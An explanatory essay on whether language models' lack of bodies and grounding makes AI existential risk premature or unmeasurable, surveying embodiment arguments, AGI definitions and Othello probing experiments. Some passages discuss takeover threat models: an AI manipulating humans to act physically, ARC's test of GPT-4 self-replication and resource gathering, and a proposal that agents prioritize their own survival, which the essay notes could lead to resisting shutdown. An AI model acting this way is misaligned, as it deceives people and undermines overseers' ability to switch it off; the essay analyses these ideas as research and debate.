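# Are language models too far from general intelligence for existential risk to be measured? The embodiment argument and the timeline evidence

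## The objection, step by step, and the terms it uses

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction, or leave humanity alive with its prospects permanently and severely reduced. In 1951 Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Olle Häggström quotes this passage at the start of his lecture *AI risk as a global environmental problem* (2023). In May 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

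One objection to the recent alarm about language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, is that talk of extinction is premature. These models have no body and know the world only through text, so, the argument goes, they remain far from human intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in 2023 that current models "just do not understand how the world works" and cannot plan or really reason. Business Insider reported that he also called the debate over existential risk "very premature" while nobody knows how to build a machine that learns as well as a cat. PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* reports that, in the same interview, he compared regulating AI now to regulating aviation before modern aeroplanes existed. On Twitter he said more bluntly that "until we have a semi credible design,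 we are discussing the sex of angels"; a LessWrong post, *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, preserves the exchange.

Written out as an argument, the objection has five steps:

1. General intelligence requires a body, or some other grounding in a world.
2. Language models have neither.
3. Language models are therefore far from general intelligence.
4. Existential risk from AI arises only with general intelligence.
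5. Nobody can now measure a risk that depends on a distant technology.

The steps come from different people, and a sceptic need not accept all of them. If any step fails, the argument does not establish its conclusion, although a sceptic may still have other reasons to accept a later step.

### Models, agents, grounding and bodies

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, trained on vast amounts of writing to predict the next piece of text. Developers now usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the training procedure adjusts its numbers to make rewarded answers more likely. Many models also take in images and use software tools such as a web browser.

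An agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The program gives the model a goal and a description of the situation. The model writes out an action (a search, a line of code, a click), and the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input, repeating this until the task ends. The model itself produces only text, but the program acts on that text, so "it only writes words" is a poor description of an agent with a bank login.

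Grounding is a link between a system's symbols or internal states and the things they are about. A child connects "hot" with a burnt finger. A model trained only on text learns the word from how it appears with other words, and researchers disagree about whether those patterns amount to an indirect link to heat.

Embodiment means having a body through which a system senses and acts. The body may be physical, such as a robot arm, or virtual, such as a character in a simulated kitchen. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, use the term "embodied AI" more narrowly, for systems that exist in, learn from and act in the physical world. They contrast it with virtual AI, which would include the simulated character. A system can also have some grounding without embodiment. For example, a network that receives pictures from a fixed camera has some link to the objects in front of it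 but no means of touching them.

### Where the chain can break

Published arguments that intelligence needs a body or a world differ on what exactly it needs. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a sceptical commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, collects several. The computer scientist Jacob Browning and LeCun wrote in 2023 that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence", and they recommend machines that interact directly with their environment. The philosopher Shannon Vallor holds that general intelligence requires sentience, and that nothing inside a language model could support an experience such as pain. David Silver of DeepMind and the Turing Award winner Richard Sutton call for data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. An agent that writes a program, runs it and reads the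 error message arguably already meets Silver and Sutton's condition, though it has no body and, as far as anyone can tell, no feelings.

The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI embodiment and neuroscience* makes the weaker claim that embodiment could greatly improve a network's understanding, and that algorithms may struggle to generalise well without it. If a body helps but isn't necessary, a system without one might reach the same abilities with more data, and step 1 fails as stated.

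Häggström suggests testing each complaint about language models by asking whether it would count equally against human intelligence. The complaint that they are "just multiplication of giant matrices" does badly on this test, since a single neuron is no more impressive than a multiplication. The complaint that they lack bodies and grounding passes, because people have both.

Step 2, that language models have neither, describes particular machines at a particular date. Engineers can make it false by connecting a model to cameras and motors, whatever philosophers conclude about step 1. The argument therefore has a gap, because a missing body puts a system *far* from general intelligence only if the body and the learning that goes with it would take a long time to supply.

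Many sceptics reach step 3 without any premise about bodies, so showing that intelligence needs no body would not answer them. In *At least an equal level of data efficiency*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer doubts that AGI is near because current methods need too much data and cope badly with novelty. The writer argues that driving is routine work, so methods that cannot handle it will do worse at science or management. But the writer treats physical skill only as evidence about general ability, and says that an AI which could drive, load dishwashers and work an assembly line, but could not do science, would be economically transformative and still not AGI. LeCun's own case also rests partly on planning and reasoning. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records him still saying in May 2025 that scaling up language models would not be enough to produce human-level AI, and Brookings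 notes that most AI researchers in a 2025 survey shared this doubt about scaling.

LeCun claims, however, that human-level AI is far off, not that it is impossible. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, another forum post, reproduces slides in which he rejects the term AGI but expects machines eventually to surpass human intelligence in every domain where humans are intelligent. Judgements about how far off such AI is have a mixed record. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he admitted that people in the field, himself included, had been surprised by how well language models worked. Many of the people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2023 and early 2024 expected the first human-level AI to come from the same paradigm as GPT-4 with some additions, although the interviewees were already concerned about the risk and do not represent the field.

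Such judgements also go out of date quickly. In July 2025 Brookings found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (February 2026), cites an estimate that one model succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. It also quotes OpenAI's description of a new model as "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI was describing its own product, but Brookings could not have written its sentence unchanged a year later.

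Some people on both sides of the debate accept step 4, that existential risk arises only with general intelligence. People who warn of existential risk commonly expect uncontrollable systems to follow the creation of AGI, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. On the other side, Brookings argues that today's systems are narrow, so their failures stay inside particular domains and are limited in scope even when the consequences are dire. Sarma and colleagues think that dangerous abilities may come before AGI under any definition, and name cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety frameworks on that assumption, tying stricter protocols to specific dangerous abilities. Confining failures to one domain offers little reassurance if that domain is the design of pathogens. Still, Sarma and colleagues describe the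 risks they have in mind as "significant", which is well short of existential, and anyone who rejects step 4 needs to explain how a narrow ability could end or cripple a civilisation.

The embodiment argument also makes a second claim, that an AI without a body lacks the means to do harm. Häggström calls it a common objection that a dangerous AI would surely have to affect the physical world and "not just write stuff in text windows". A person could hold this view however intelligent they thought the AI might become. Häggström repeats a taxonomy that separates the two doubts. "Fizzlers" think that artificial superintelligence will not happen, while "how-skeptics" think that it could not take over or destroy the world. He replies to the how-skeptics that an AI without robots can use humans, through social manipulation. This reply works for anything people will do for money or because they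 have been deceived, but it works less well for explaining how an AI would keep power stations running after the people were gone.

Some people who expect AI to cause disaster also think its physical limits matter. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous researcher on the alignment team of a major AI laboratory does not expect AI to seriously marginalise most people until robots improve, which could take another 10 or 20 years.

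### Which general intelligence?

Steps 3 and 4 both use "general intelligence", and the argument holds only if it means the same thing in both. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive work. Definitions differ most on physical work. The table compares the main ones, most of them as Sarma and colleagues describe them. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour come from surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. TED-AI ("top human-expert dominating AI") comes from forecasting models. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues based their definition on a psychological theory of human cognition.

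| Term | What it requires | Physical work included? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work, at or above human level | Unclear; it depends on which tasks count and on what "most" means |
| HLMI, older wording (Müller and Bostrom) | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | In part; many professions are manual, but "most" allows exceptions |
| HLMI, AI Impacts wording | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers, without help | Yes |
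| Full automation of labour | Machines could take over every occupation completely | Yes |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, as well as the best human professionals | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI | The cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult, across ten domains | No |
| Transformative AI | Change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution | Not by definition; it depends on what such change would take |

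Sarma and colleagues define HLMI in some places by "most professions" and in others by "every task", and in one place they use both wordings for the same survey. Language models drafted most of their text and the human researchers revised it, which may be how the inconsistency arose. The difference matters because a machine could meet the first definition decades before one met the second.

Which step is harder to defend depends on the definition of general intelligence. If it includes plumbing and nursing, step 1 is almost trivially true, since fixing a pipe requires some kind of body. But step 4 is then hard to believe, because it is not obvious why a machine that outperforms every virologist and programmer would be harmless just because it can't do physical work. Under a purely cognitive definition such as TED-AI, step 4 looks more reasonable, but step 1 needs an argument. Hendrycks and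 colleagues' definition gives GPT-4 a score of 27 per cent and GPT-5 a score of 57 per cent, and nothing in it rules out a score of 100 for a system without a body.

Forecast dates have the same ambiguity. In a single survey, AI researchers gave median dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. The survey's wording includes physical work in both targets, so physical work alone cannot explain the 69-year gap. The phrasing of the questions probably explains much of it. Only some of the AGI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus include a robotics test.

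Some frameworks set thresholds by the amount of computation used to train a model rather than by the model's abilities. This computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures total computation and FLOP/s measures its rate, so a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Sarma and colleagues consider such thresholds relatively easy to observe but crude, because the amount of computation does not determine what a system can do.

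### What it would mean to measure the risk

"Measurable" has at least three meanings in this debate, and step 5 fares differently under each.

An insurer measures the risk of house fires by counting past fires. Nobody can measure the risk of human extinction by AI this way, because it has never happened and nobody would be left to record it if it did. In this sense the sceptic is right that the risk can't be measured. But this would still be true if AGI arrived tomorrow, and it is also true of extinction through nuclear war, so the conclusion doesn't depend on how far away the technology is or on steps 1 to 4.

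Researchers can also measure whether a system has an ability, or shows a behaviour, that a catastrophe would require. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could replicate itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. The result, which Häggström quotes, favours the sceptic, but it is still a measurement of a language model with no body. If a model fails such a test, researchers learn little about the next one, and a pass shows only that one condition for a disaster is in place, not how probable the disaster is.

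The remaining sense is a probability elicited from a judge. The anonymous researcher whom AI Impacts interviewed put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the chance that it permanently disempowers humanity by then at 85 per cent. Permanent disempowerment normally counts as an existential catastrophe, so a reader who takes "existential" to mean "extinction" will understate the researcher's estimate of existential risk by a factor of more than three. The researcher also said that details of what AI systems can do now matter little to these beliefs, and that the evidence is weaker and more speculative than the evidence usually behind expensive policies. The numbers rest on the researcher's record of good calibration, the accomplishments of others who agree, and the poor quality of the counterarguments. They accurately reflect a judgement, but nobody can check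 them as one checks a fire table.

LeCun's demand for a design is most persuasive against probabilities of this last kind. How a machine fails depends on how it works, so a forecaster in 1850 would have had no basis for estimating the crash rate of jet airliners. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) gives a related reason for patience. He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's remark that somewhat less intelligent and less belligerent machines would appear long before the truly dangerous ones, and infers that people will see new security risks coming. He does worry, though, about AI and robots that act on the world directly.

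An unmeasured risk may still be large, however, though it is easily mistaken for a small one. After the line about angels, LeCun added that the worst outcome would be a failure to make such systems safe, in which case "we won't deploy them". The LessWrong writer objected that this amounts to putting the risk at zero, which is a confident estimate. Calling general intelligence "remote", as Brookings does, is also a forecast, and someone who thinks the technology is too obscure to assess has little basis for saying how far off it is. Brookings concludes only that existential risk is not today's most urgent research priority and that there is plenty of time to work on it.

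Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, starts from the same uncertainty but reaches a different conclusion. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he argues that when nobody can rule out an extreme outcome, rational decision-making leads to the precautionary principle. His argument doesn't require a measured probability, but it does require some reason to think the probability is more than negligible, because people can imagine any number of catastrophes. That reason has to come from tests of AI systems' abilities or from the considered judgement of people who have studied the question.

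## The argument that intelligence needs a body or a world to act in

Long before computers existed, philosophers disagreed about whether thought depends on the senses. Aquinas held that nothing reaches the intellect without passing through the senses, while Descartes believed that a pure intellect could think without them. People who now say that AI needs a body rely on at least four arguments, which concern the meaning of symbols, the course of evolution, the amount of information in text, and the evidence that would convince an observer. Each argument implies a different requirement for a machine, and some of these requirements have little to do with bodies.

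### Symbols defined by other symbols

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a machine could have meaning of their own, rather than meaning that comes only from the people who read them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese, with no knowledge of any language, from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters, never to an actual horse or river.

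The argument is that a symbol gets its meaning from a link to something that is not a symbol, and that a system handling only symbols has no such link, so its symbols mean nothing in themselves. Harnad was writing about programs that manipulated words and logical expressions by explicit rules. As a solution, he proposed a hybrid machine that would build meaning from the bottom up by tying the names of categories to representations that come from the senses. Neural networks would make that connection.

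Language models are neural networks, but a model trained only on text still seems unable to connect words to anything but other words. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains why. The model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector, a long list of numbers. As it learns to predict the next token, words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Since the model learns only from text, the vectors record how words relate to other words, and it is hard to see how they could be about anything else.

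In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the difficulty with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals without seeing the things the signals describe. It then cuts the cable and answers both people itself.

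Bender and Koller concluded that the octopus means nothing by its messages. They also predicted that the castaways would eventually discover it, for example by asking how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that the language models of 2023 often gave plausible answers to such questions, and in their version of the story the castaways might never notice the switch. This matters for AI risk because the argument limits what a text-trained system can do only if the octopus must eventually fail. Otherwise, the argument is just about what the octopus's words mean. An undetected octopus could still persuade a castaway to eat a poisonous berry, whether or not its words meant anything.

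### Thought and reference without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, rejects the idea that thinking requires senses. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery. It might start with arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two, and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The description does not seem contradictory, and Chalmers treats what we can coherently conceive as possible unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

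Some psychologists hold that every concept consists partly of sensory material. Chalmers accepts this for "red" but not for "two", and says that the evidence on abstract subjects such as mathematics favours concepts that belong to no particular sense. He finds the same pattern in theories that thought depends on the body, on action or on tools in the environment. The research supports the claim that *some* thinking depends on these things, but the objection to language models works only if *all* of it does.

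A pure thinker could not fully grasp redness or know how to ride a bicycle, and it would understand space only as mathematics. Language would help it considerably. A being that received text could learn to think about Barack Obama, because the word "Obama" traces back through many speakers to the man. Chalmers says that whether a language model's text input counts as a sense depends on whether a sense is any channel from outside or must involve something like sensory experience.

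Chalmers calls his own arguments quick and far from conclusive, and he does not claim that language models think. He also thinks it very likely that a human born with no working senses would never develop thought. So he has shown, at most, that thought without senses is possible, which gives little evidence of how soon engineers could build a system that thinks this way.

Coelho Mollo and Millière, writing about language models, separate five things that researchers call grounding. They argue that only one, reference, solves Harnad's problem. Reference is the link between a representation and the thing in the world that it is about. Harnad's remedy would tie the word "football" to a stored image of kicking, but that only connects one internal state to another and doesn't explain what makes the image about football.

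Philosophers who study how mental states come to be about things mostly agree that two things are involved. The first is a causal connection that carries information, as smoke carries information about fire. The second is a history of learning or selection that gives the state a function it can fail to perform. For example, evolution selected certain neurons in the visual system because they respond to edges, so if one fires when no edge is present, it misrepresents what is there.

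Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can have both a connection to the world and a function that depends on how the world is. People write about the world they live in, so a model trained on their text is indirectly connected to it. Most people are connected to enriched uranium in a similar way, since they have never been near it but can talk about it because others have told them about it. The function is harder to find, because predicting the next token is a task entirely within language. Coelho Mollo and Millière find it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and the training procedure rewards the kinds of answer they prefer. If the raters reward truthfulness, the model acquires a function that it fails to perform when it makes a false statement. A weakness of this argument is that raters can reward only what they believe to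 be true, so the training also favours errors that they share.

The same paper concludes that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. It argues against sufficiency with a thought experiment in which brain implants record everything millions of people see, hear and do over their whole lives. A network trained to predict these recordings would have as many connections between words, sights and movements as anyone could want, but it would still be learning from other people's contact with the world, as a language model does.

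*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions what reference achieves if it is not evidence of understanding, which Coelho Mollo and Millière decline to attribute to models. This is a fair objection if the question is whether models understand. But Harnad's argument rests on the absence of a link between symbols and things, so an indirect link is enough to answer it.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models and Why LLMs Circumvent the Symbol Grounding Problem*, do not accept that the link belongs to the model. They compare how a person and a model get from a question to a claim about the world. A person can interpret written sources and can also observe the world directly. A model is trained on text that people wrote and produces an output that a person then interprets, so the model itself has no direct contact with the world.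 On this view, models get around the grounding problem by using content that people have already grounded, and their apparent competence derives from human experience.

Floridi and colleagues also give a mathematical criterion for when this borrowing works. Let P_human(h) be the set of claims that a suitably idealised person in situation h could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(h) the set of claims that a reader draws from the model's answer. The answer is sound when P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), that is, when the idealised person could also reach every claim in it. Any claim outside that set counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. Floridi and colleagues regard such failures as built into the architecture.

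If they are right, a model without senses is limited, but how much depends on the subject. An idealised mathematician could derive theorems that no actual person has noticed, so the criterion allows a great deal of progress in mathematics. It allows almost no knowledge of facts that nobody has recorded, such as the temperature in a particular freezer this morning. A thermometer connected to the model would supply that fact and add the link to the world that the diagram lacks.

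### From human history to a general rule

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whom Schneier quotes on dangerous machines, gave a different reason for starting with bodies in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that can move, sense their surroundings and survive, whereas writing is only about 5,000 years old. Brooks inferred that moving and sensing are the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once those abilities exist. He therefore built walking robots modelled on insects.

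The argument has two premises, that human reasoning grew out of bodily skill and that how long an ability took to evolve indicates how hard it is to build. Its conclusion is that AI researchers must also start with bodily skill. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers handle chess and mathematics fairly easily but need enormous resources to grasp an object. The history of computing supports the second premise better than the conclusion, because bodily skill is hard for machines but they became good at chess without it.

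*Position: A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) supports the argument with a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein placed two kittens in a carousel. One could move and control the carousel, while the other could only watch. Both received the same visual input, but only the active kitten's vision developed normally. Paolo and colleagues take this as evidence that embodied interaction shapes cognitive abilities, and add that every known form of intelligence has a body.

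The passive kitten, however, also had a body. It lacked control over what it saw, so the experiment is evidence for the importance of interaction rather than embodiment, and a program can interact with its surroundings without limbs. The result also concerns the visual development of a young animal, so we cannot infer from it whether a network trained in another way needs the same experience to reason about contracts or proteins.

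All known intelligence has a body, but the known examples are few and related to one another. Every known intelligent creature is also made of cells and descended from other living things, and few people would say that intelligence requires either. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) points out that humans are the only available example of general intelligence, so researchers work from a sample of one. Bakshi therefore proposes to keep a requirement only if every general intelligence would need it, and to discard features that humans merely happen to have.

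This is the right test, but applying it takes judgement because there is no second example to check the answer against. Bakshi thinks symbol grounding passes, partly because an agent whose symbols had no connection to a shared world could not testify in court or support the coordination that markets need. But those are requirements for taking part in human institutions, and a machine could conceivably be very capable and very dangerous without meeting them.

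Ma and Narayanan suggest that bodies and intelligence go together because creatures had to become intelligent to stay alive in a changing physical world, which is a long and difficult goal. On this account, a body is not essential, and another sufficiently difficult goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment might also produce intelligence. Nobody has shown that such an environment exists, but the explanation accounts for the known cases as well as Brooks's does.

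The parallel between language models and evolution also fails for a simpler reason. Brooks's history describes how intelligence arose from nothing, whereas a model starts with the writing of people who are products of that history, much as a student can learn geometry without rediscovering it. The evolutionary argument may well show that writers needed bodies before there could be anything to read. To show that a model trained on their writing needs one too, a sceptic has to argue that the most important knowledge was never written down.

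### How much of the world fits into text

In early 2024, LeCun supported this argument by comparing the amount of text used to train a large language model with the amount of visual data a four-year-old child has received. The model's text came to about 10^13 tokens at roughly 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. The child had been awake for about 16,000 hours (5.76 × 10^7 seconds), and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes per second, so the child had received about 1.15 × 10^15 bytes. That is nearly 60 times as much data as the model received, a ratio LeCun rounded to 50.

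The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. In later talks LeCun lowered his estimate of the flow through the optic nerves to about 2 megabytes per second, which gives the child 1.15 × 10^14 bytes, and raised his figure for the text to 3 × 10^13 tokens of 3 bytes each, or 9 × 10^13 bytes. The child then receives 1.3 times as much data as the text contains, down from nearly 60 times. Because the two amounts are now almost the same, the argument has to depend on the kind of information the child receives.

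Counting bytes is a poor way to compare what a child sees with what a language model reads. Much of what a child sees in one second repeats what it saw in the second before, while a paragraph may condense months of somebody's observation. People born blind receive almost no visual data and still develop general intelligence, so general intelligence does not depend on the volume of that data. They do have touch, hearing and movement, so their case does not show that a mind can do without senses.

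The better version of the argument is that some knowledge can't be put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and knowing how to ride a bicycle is a familiar example. In *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), Yonatan Bisk and colleagues listed five sources from which a system might learn language, ordered from narrowest to broadest: small collections of text, the whole internet, perception, bodily action and social life. They argued that a system limited to text misses what the last three provide.

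But if the problem is missing data, other kinds of data can fill the gap. Sixteen thousand hours of video is little by internet standards, and a network can train on it without a body. Ma and Narayanan cite work in which systems learned physical concepts such as gravity from visual material alone. LeCun's numbers therefore support learning from more than text, but they don't establish whether the learner has to move.

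In *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a 2025 essay for The Gradient, Benjamin Spiegel doubts that researchers will reach general intelligence by joining components for text, images and action. He wants them to treat interaction with an environment as the starting point. He is also unimpressed by evidence that a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello had formed an internal model of the board. He observes that people can play Othello with pen and paper but cannot sweep a floor that way. This is a good reason not to generalise from board games to housework, but a weaker reason to doubt that a system without a body could do the many kinds of work that people already do with symbols.

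In the debate slides *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) gives some evidence on whether senses improve purely intellectual performance. He reports that OpenAI tested GPT-4 on standardised examinations, such as law exams, with and without the ability to process images, and that the two versions usually scored about the same. He suggests that the small advantages of the version with images may reflect facts that were in the training pictures but missing from the text. He concludes that models need sensory grounding for some kinds of understanding but not to perform well enough on cognitive tasks. Examinations favour the second part of this conclusion, since people write them to be answered on paper.

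Ma and Narayanan reply that the narrowness of digital channels is a practical limit, not a theoretical one. But they concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, because consistent simulated environments are so hard to build, and that a body may be the only workable way to acquire physical intuition. The objection to existential risk requires only that such intelligence be far off, so a practical obstacle could be enough to support it. The size of that obstacle depends on what models learn without bodies, which no argument from principle can settle.

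### Convincing an observer

*The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) argues that a body is necessary for achieving AGI and key to demonstrating it convincingly. There is no generally accepted objective test for AGI, so people have to judge whether a system has reached it. The paper claims they would not be convinced by a system that handles only language or cannot show success in the real world.

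People may well refuse to call a system AGI until it can act in the physical world. Steve Wozniak proposed making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen as a test, and people who find that test compelling will not change their minds because of an exam score. But a system can have an ability before anyone is convinced of it. If observers refuse to call any system without a body AGI, they may classify a system as safe only because they have not been persuaded that it is general.

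Success in the real world doesn't obviously require hands, either. Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model on a server that can browse the internet, keep files and write its own tools. A cooperative person gives it the goal of making a certain amount of money in a fixed time, and carries out its instructions where a website requires a human. The model sells code fixes and small programs, measures which activity earns most, and shifts its effort accordingly. This thought experiment assumes free computing power and an agent that works as well as possible, and it still relies on a person's body for some steps. Even so, earning real money this way would be better evidence of general ability than moving a cup.

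### Needing grounding and needing a body

Ma and Narayanan's distinction between grounding and embodiment helps sort these arguments. They count only presence in physical space as embodiment. A body provides grounding, but a file system or a market might too.

Their conclusion rests on a definition of intelligence. They extract four properties from five published definitions: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. Then they ask what each property requires.

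- Motivation requires grounding, because a system that only predicts symbols has no reason to rank one state of affairs above another.
- Prediction does not require grounding, since language models predict text very well from its statistics alone.
- Understanding causes requires a system to act and observe the results, in an environment whose rules stay the same.
- Learning from experience requires a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones and a method for reaching more of the good ones. Programs that mastered chess and Go by trial and error had both, in environments with no physical content.

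None of the four properties refers to a body, so intelligence as the authors define it does not need one. Three of the four require grounding, and prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions, so grounding is necessary. The authors admit that this reasoning is only as strong as their list of properties. A sceptic who adds "skill in the physical world" as a fifth property would conclude that intelligence does need a body, so the dispute returns to how general intelligence is defined.

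Ma and Narayanan's example of grounded feedback is reinforcement learning from human preferences, which developers already apply to their models. They also say that tools ground a model's output in what the tools can do. If they are right, the premise that language models have no grounding fits a raw text predictor better than an agent that runs programs and reads the results.

### If a computer desktop counts as a world

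Some advocates of embodiment define it so broadly that software qualifies. Paolo and colleagues call an entity embodied if it can perceive its environment, interact with it, learn from it and adapt. Their examples include an intelligent router that senses traffic on a telecommunications network. They also suggest that future personal assistants built on language models could be embodied agents "within a symbolic realm". According to Ma and Narayanan, Bisk and colleagues also accept virtual embodiment. Counting a digital environment as a world affects each of the four arguments differently.

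| Argument | What it requires | A code interpreter or desktop | A simulated room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols need a link to something else | A causal connection to the things represented | Supplies it for files and programs; trees and horses remain second-hand | Supplies it for simulated objects |
| Intelligence grew out of bodily skill | Practice at sensing and moving | Does not supply it | Supplies it in part, within the limits of the simulation |
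| Text carries too little information | Data that reflect the structure of the physical world | Supplies little, unless images or video come with it | Supplies as much as the simulated physics contains |
| Only action convinces | Success that observers accept | Supplies it for work done on computers | Supplies weak evidence about real rooms |

Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, calls for AI to learn from experience but does not require it to have a body. They argue that human data alone cannot take AI much beyond human knowledge, and that agents should learn from long streams of their own actions and observations. They want rewards to come from measurable effects in the environment rather than from a person's advance judgment of an action. This addresses a weakness of training with human raters, who can reward only what they already believe is good. One of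 their main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. AlphaProof has no body and acts only in a world of formal proofs, but the checker gives it reliable feedback on its mistakes.

An agent in a digital world may still lack the stakes that living things have. Ishita (2026), in *The Ontic-Epistemic Distinction*, argues that robust general intelligence plausibly requires such stakes. A bacterium that mistakes poison for food may cease to exist, whereas a language model that states a falsehood faces no consequences. Ishita counts any system as grounded, living or not, if its errors have consequences for its survival "or goal achievement". Including goal achievement makes the condition easy to meet, since an agent whose program crashes has failed at its goal.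 If errors must instead affect survival, having a body is not enough, because a factory robot has a body but dropping a part does not threaten its survival.

Part of Ishita's evidence is also out of date. The essay cites a plateau on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that test reasoning about unfamiliar rules. The ARC Prize Foundation's July 2026 page "Claude Opus 5" reports a verified score of 97.5 per cent for that model on the first version of the test.

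Paolo and colleagues go further and propose that embodied agents should prioritize their own survival and their bonds with people, so that they learn to value the truth. They expect such agents to be easier to align with human values. People who worry about losing control of AI may conclude the opposite, because a machine that tries to preserve itself has a reason to resist being switched off.

Paolo and colleagues also object that language models are static, because they learn from a fixed collection of data and do not keep learning from later experience. This objection still applies even if a desktop counts as a world, since a model can act in an environment all day and retain nothing once the session ends, although saved notes partly help. But the objection is to how developers train and deploy models, and putting the same model in a robot would not remove it.

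A sceptic who accepts that a digital world can count as a world to act in can still argue that a system learns too little about physical things from text and software to handle them reliably or reason well about them. This claim is about what particular machines learn, so researchers can test it by examining the internals of models trained on text and by giving models physical problems to solve.

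## Experiments on what models learn from text alone

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the previous ones. These intermediate numbers are called activations. If training on text gives a model some representation of the world, the activations should contain traces of it, which researchers look for with a tool called a probe.

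To build a probe, researchers feed the model inputs with a known property, such as the names of cities whose latitudes they can look up, and record the activations. They train a much simpler program, the probe, to predict the property from the activations. A linear probe just multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the probe also predicts the latitudes of cities it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about latitude.

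A probe can succeed even if the model hasn't computed the answer, because the probe may compute it from simpler information in the activations. Researchers check for this by probing a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. A probe can also succeed when the model contains the information but doesn't use it. To test for this, researchers change the activations until the probe gives a false answer, then check whether the model's final output changes as it would if that answer were true. Many call a representation that passes both tests a world model, though they disagree about how much of the world it has to cover.

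### The board inside an Othello model

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied both tests to Othello, the game that left Spiegel unimpressed. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps. The researchers trained a small model on transcripts of 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for each square a player can choose. The transcripts did not state that the squares form a grid or that discs have colours.

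After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. Memorising games could not explain this. When Li and colleagues trained a model without the quarter of all possible games that begin with one particular opening move, its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

The probes classified each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly, misclassifying at least 20 per cent of squares, compared with about 27 per cent on a network with random weights. Probes with one extra layer misclassified only 1.7 per cent of squares at the model's best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on the random network.

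For the intervention, the researchers picked a square and edited the activations until the probe reported a different disc there. Each step of the edit followed the rule

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where x is the list of activations, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board the researchers want, and α sets the size of the step. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers also draw on earlier information that still describes the original board. Then they compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting every wrong move it included and every legal move it missed.

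Over 1,000 positions, the average error was 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had not changed. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average error was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The second result is more convincing because the model could not have seen anything like those boards in training.

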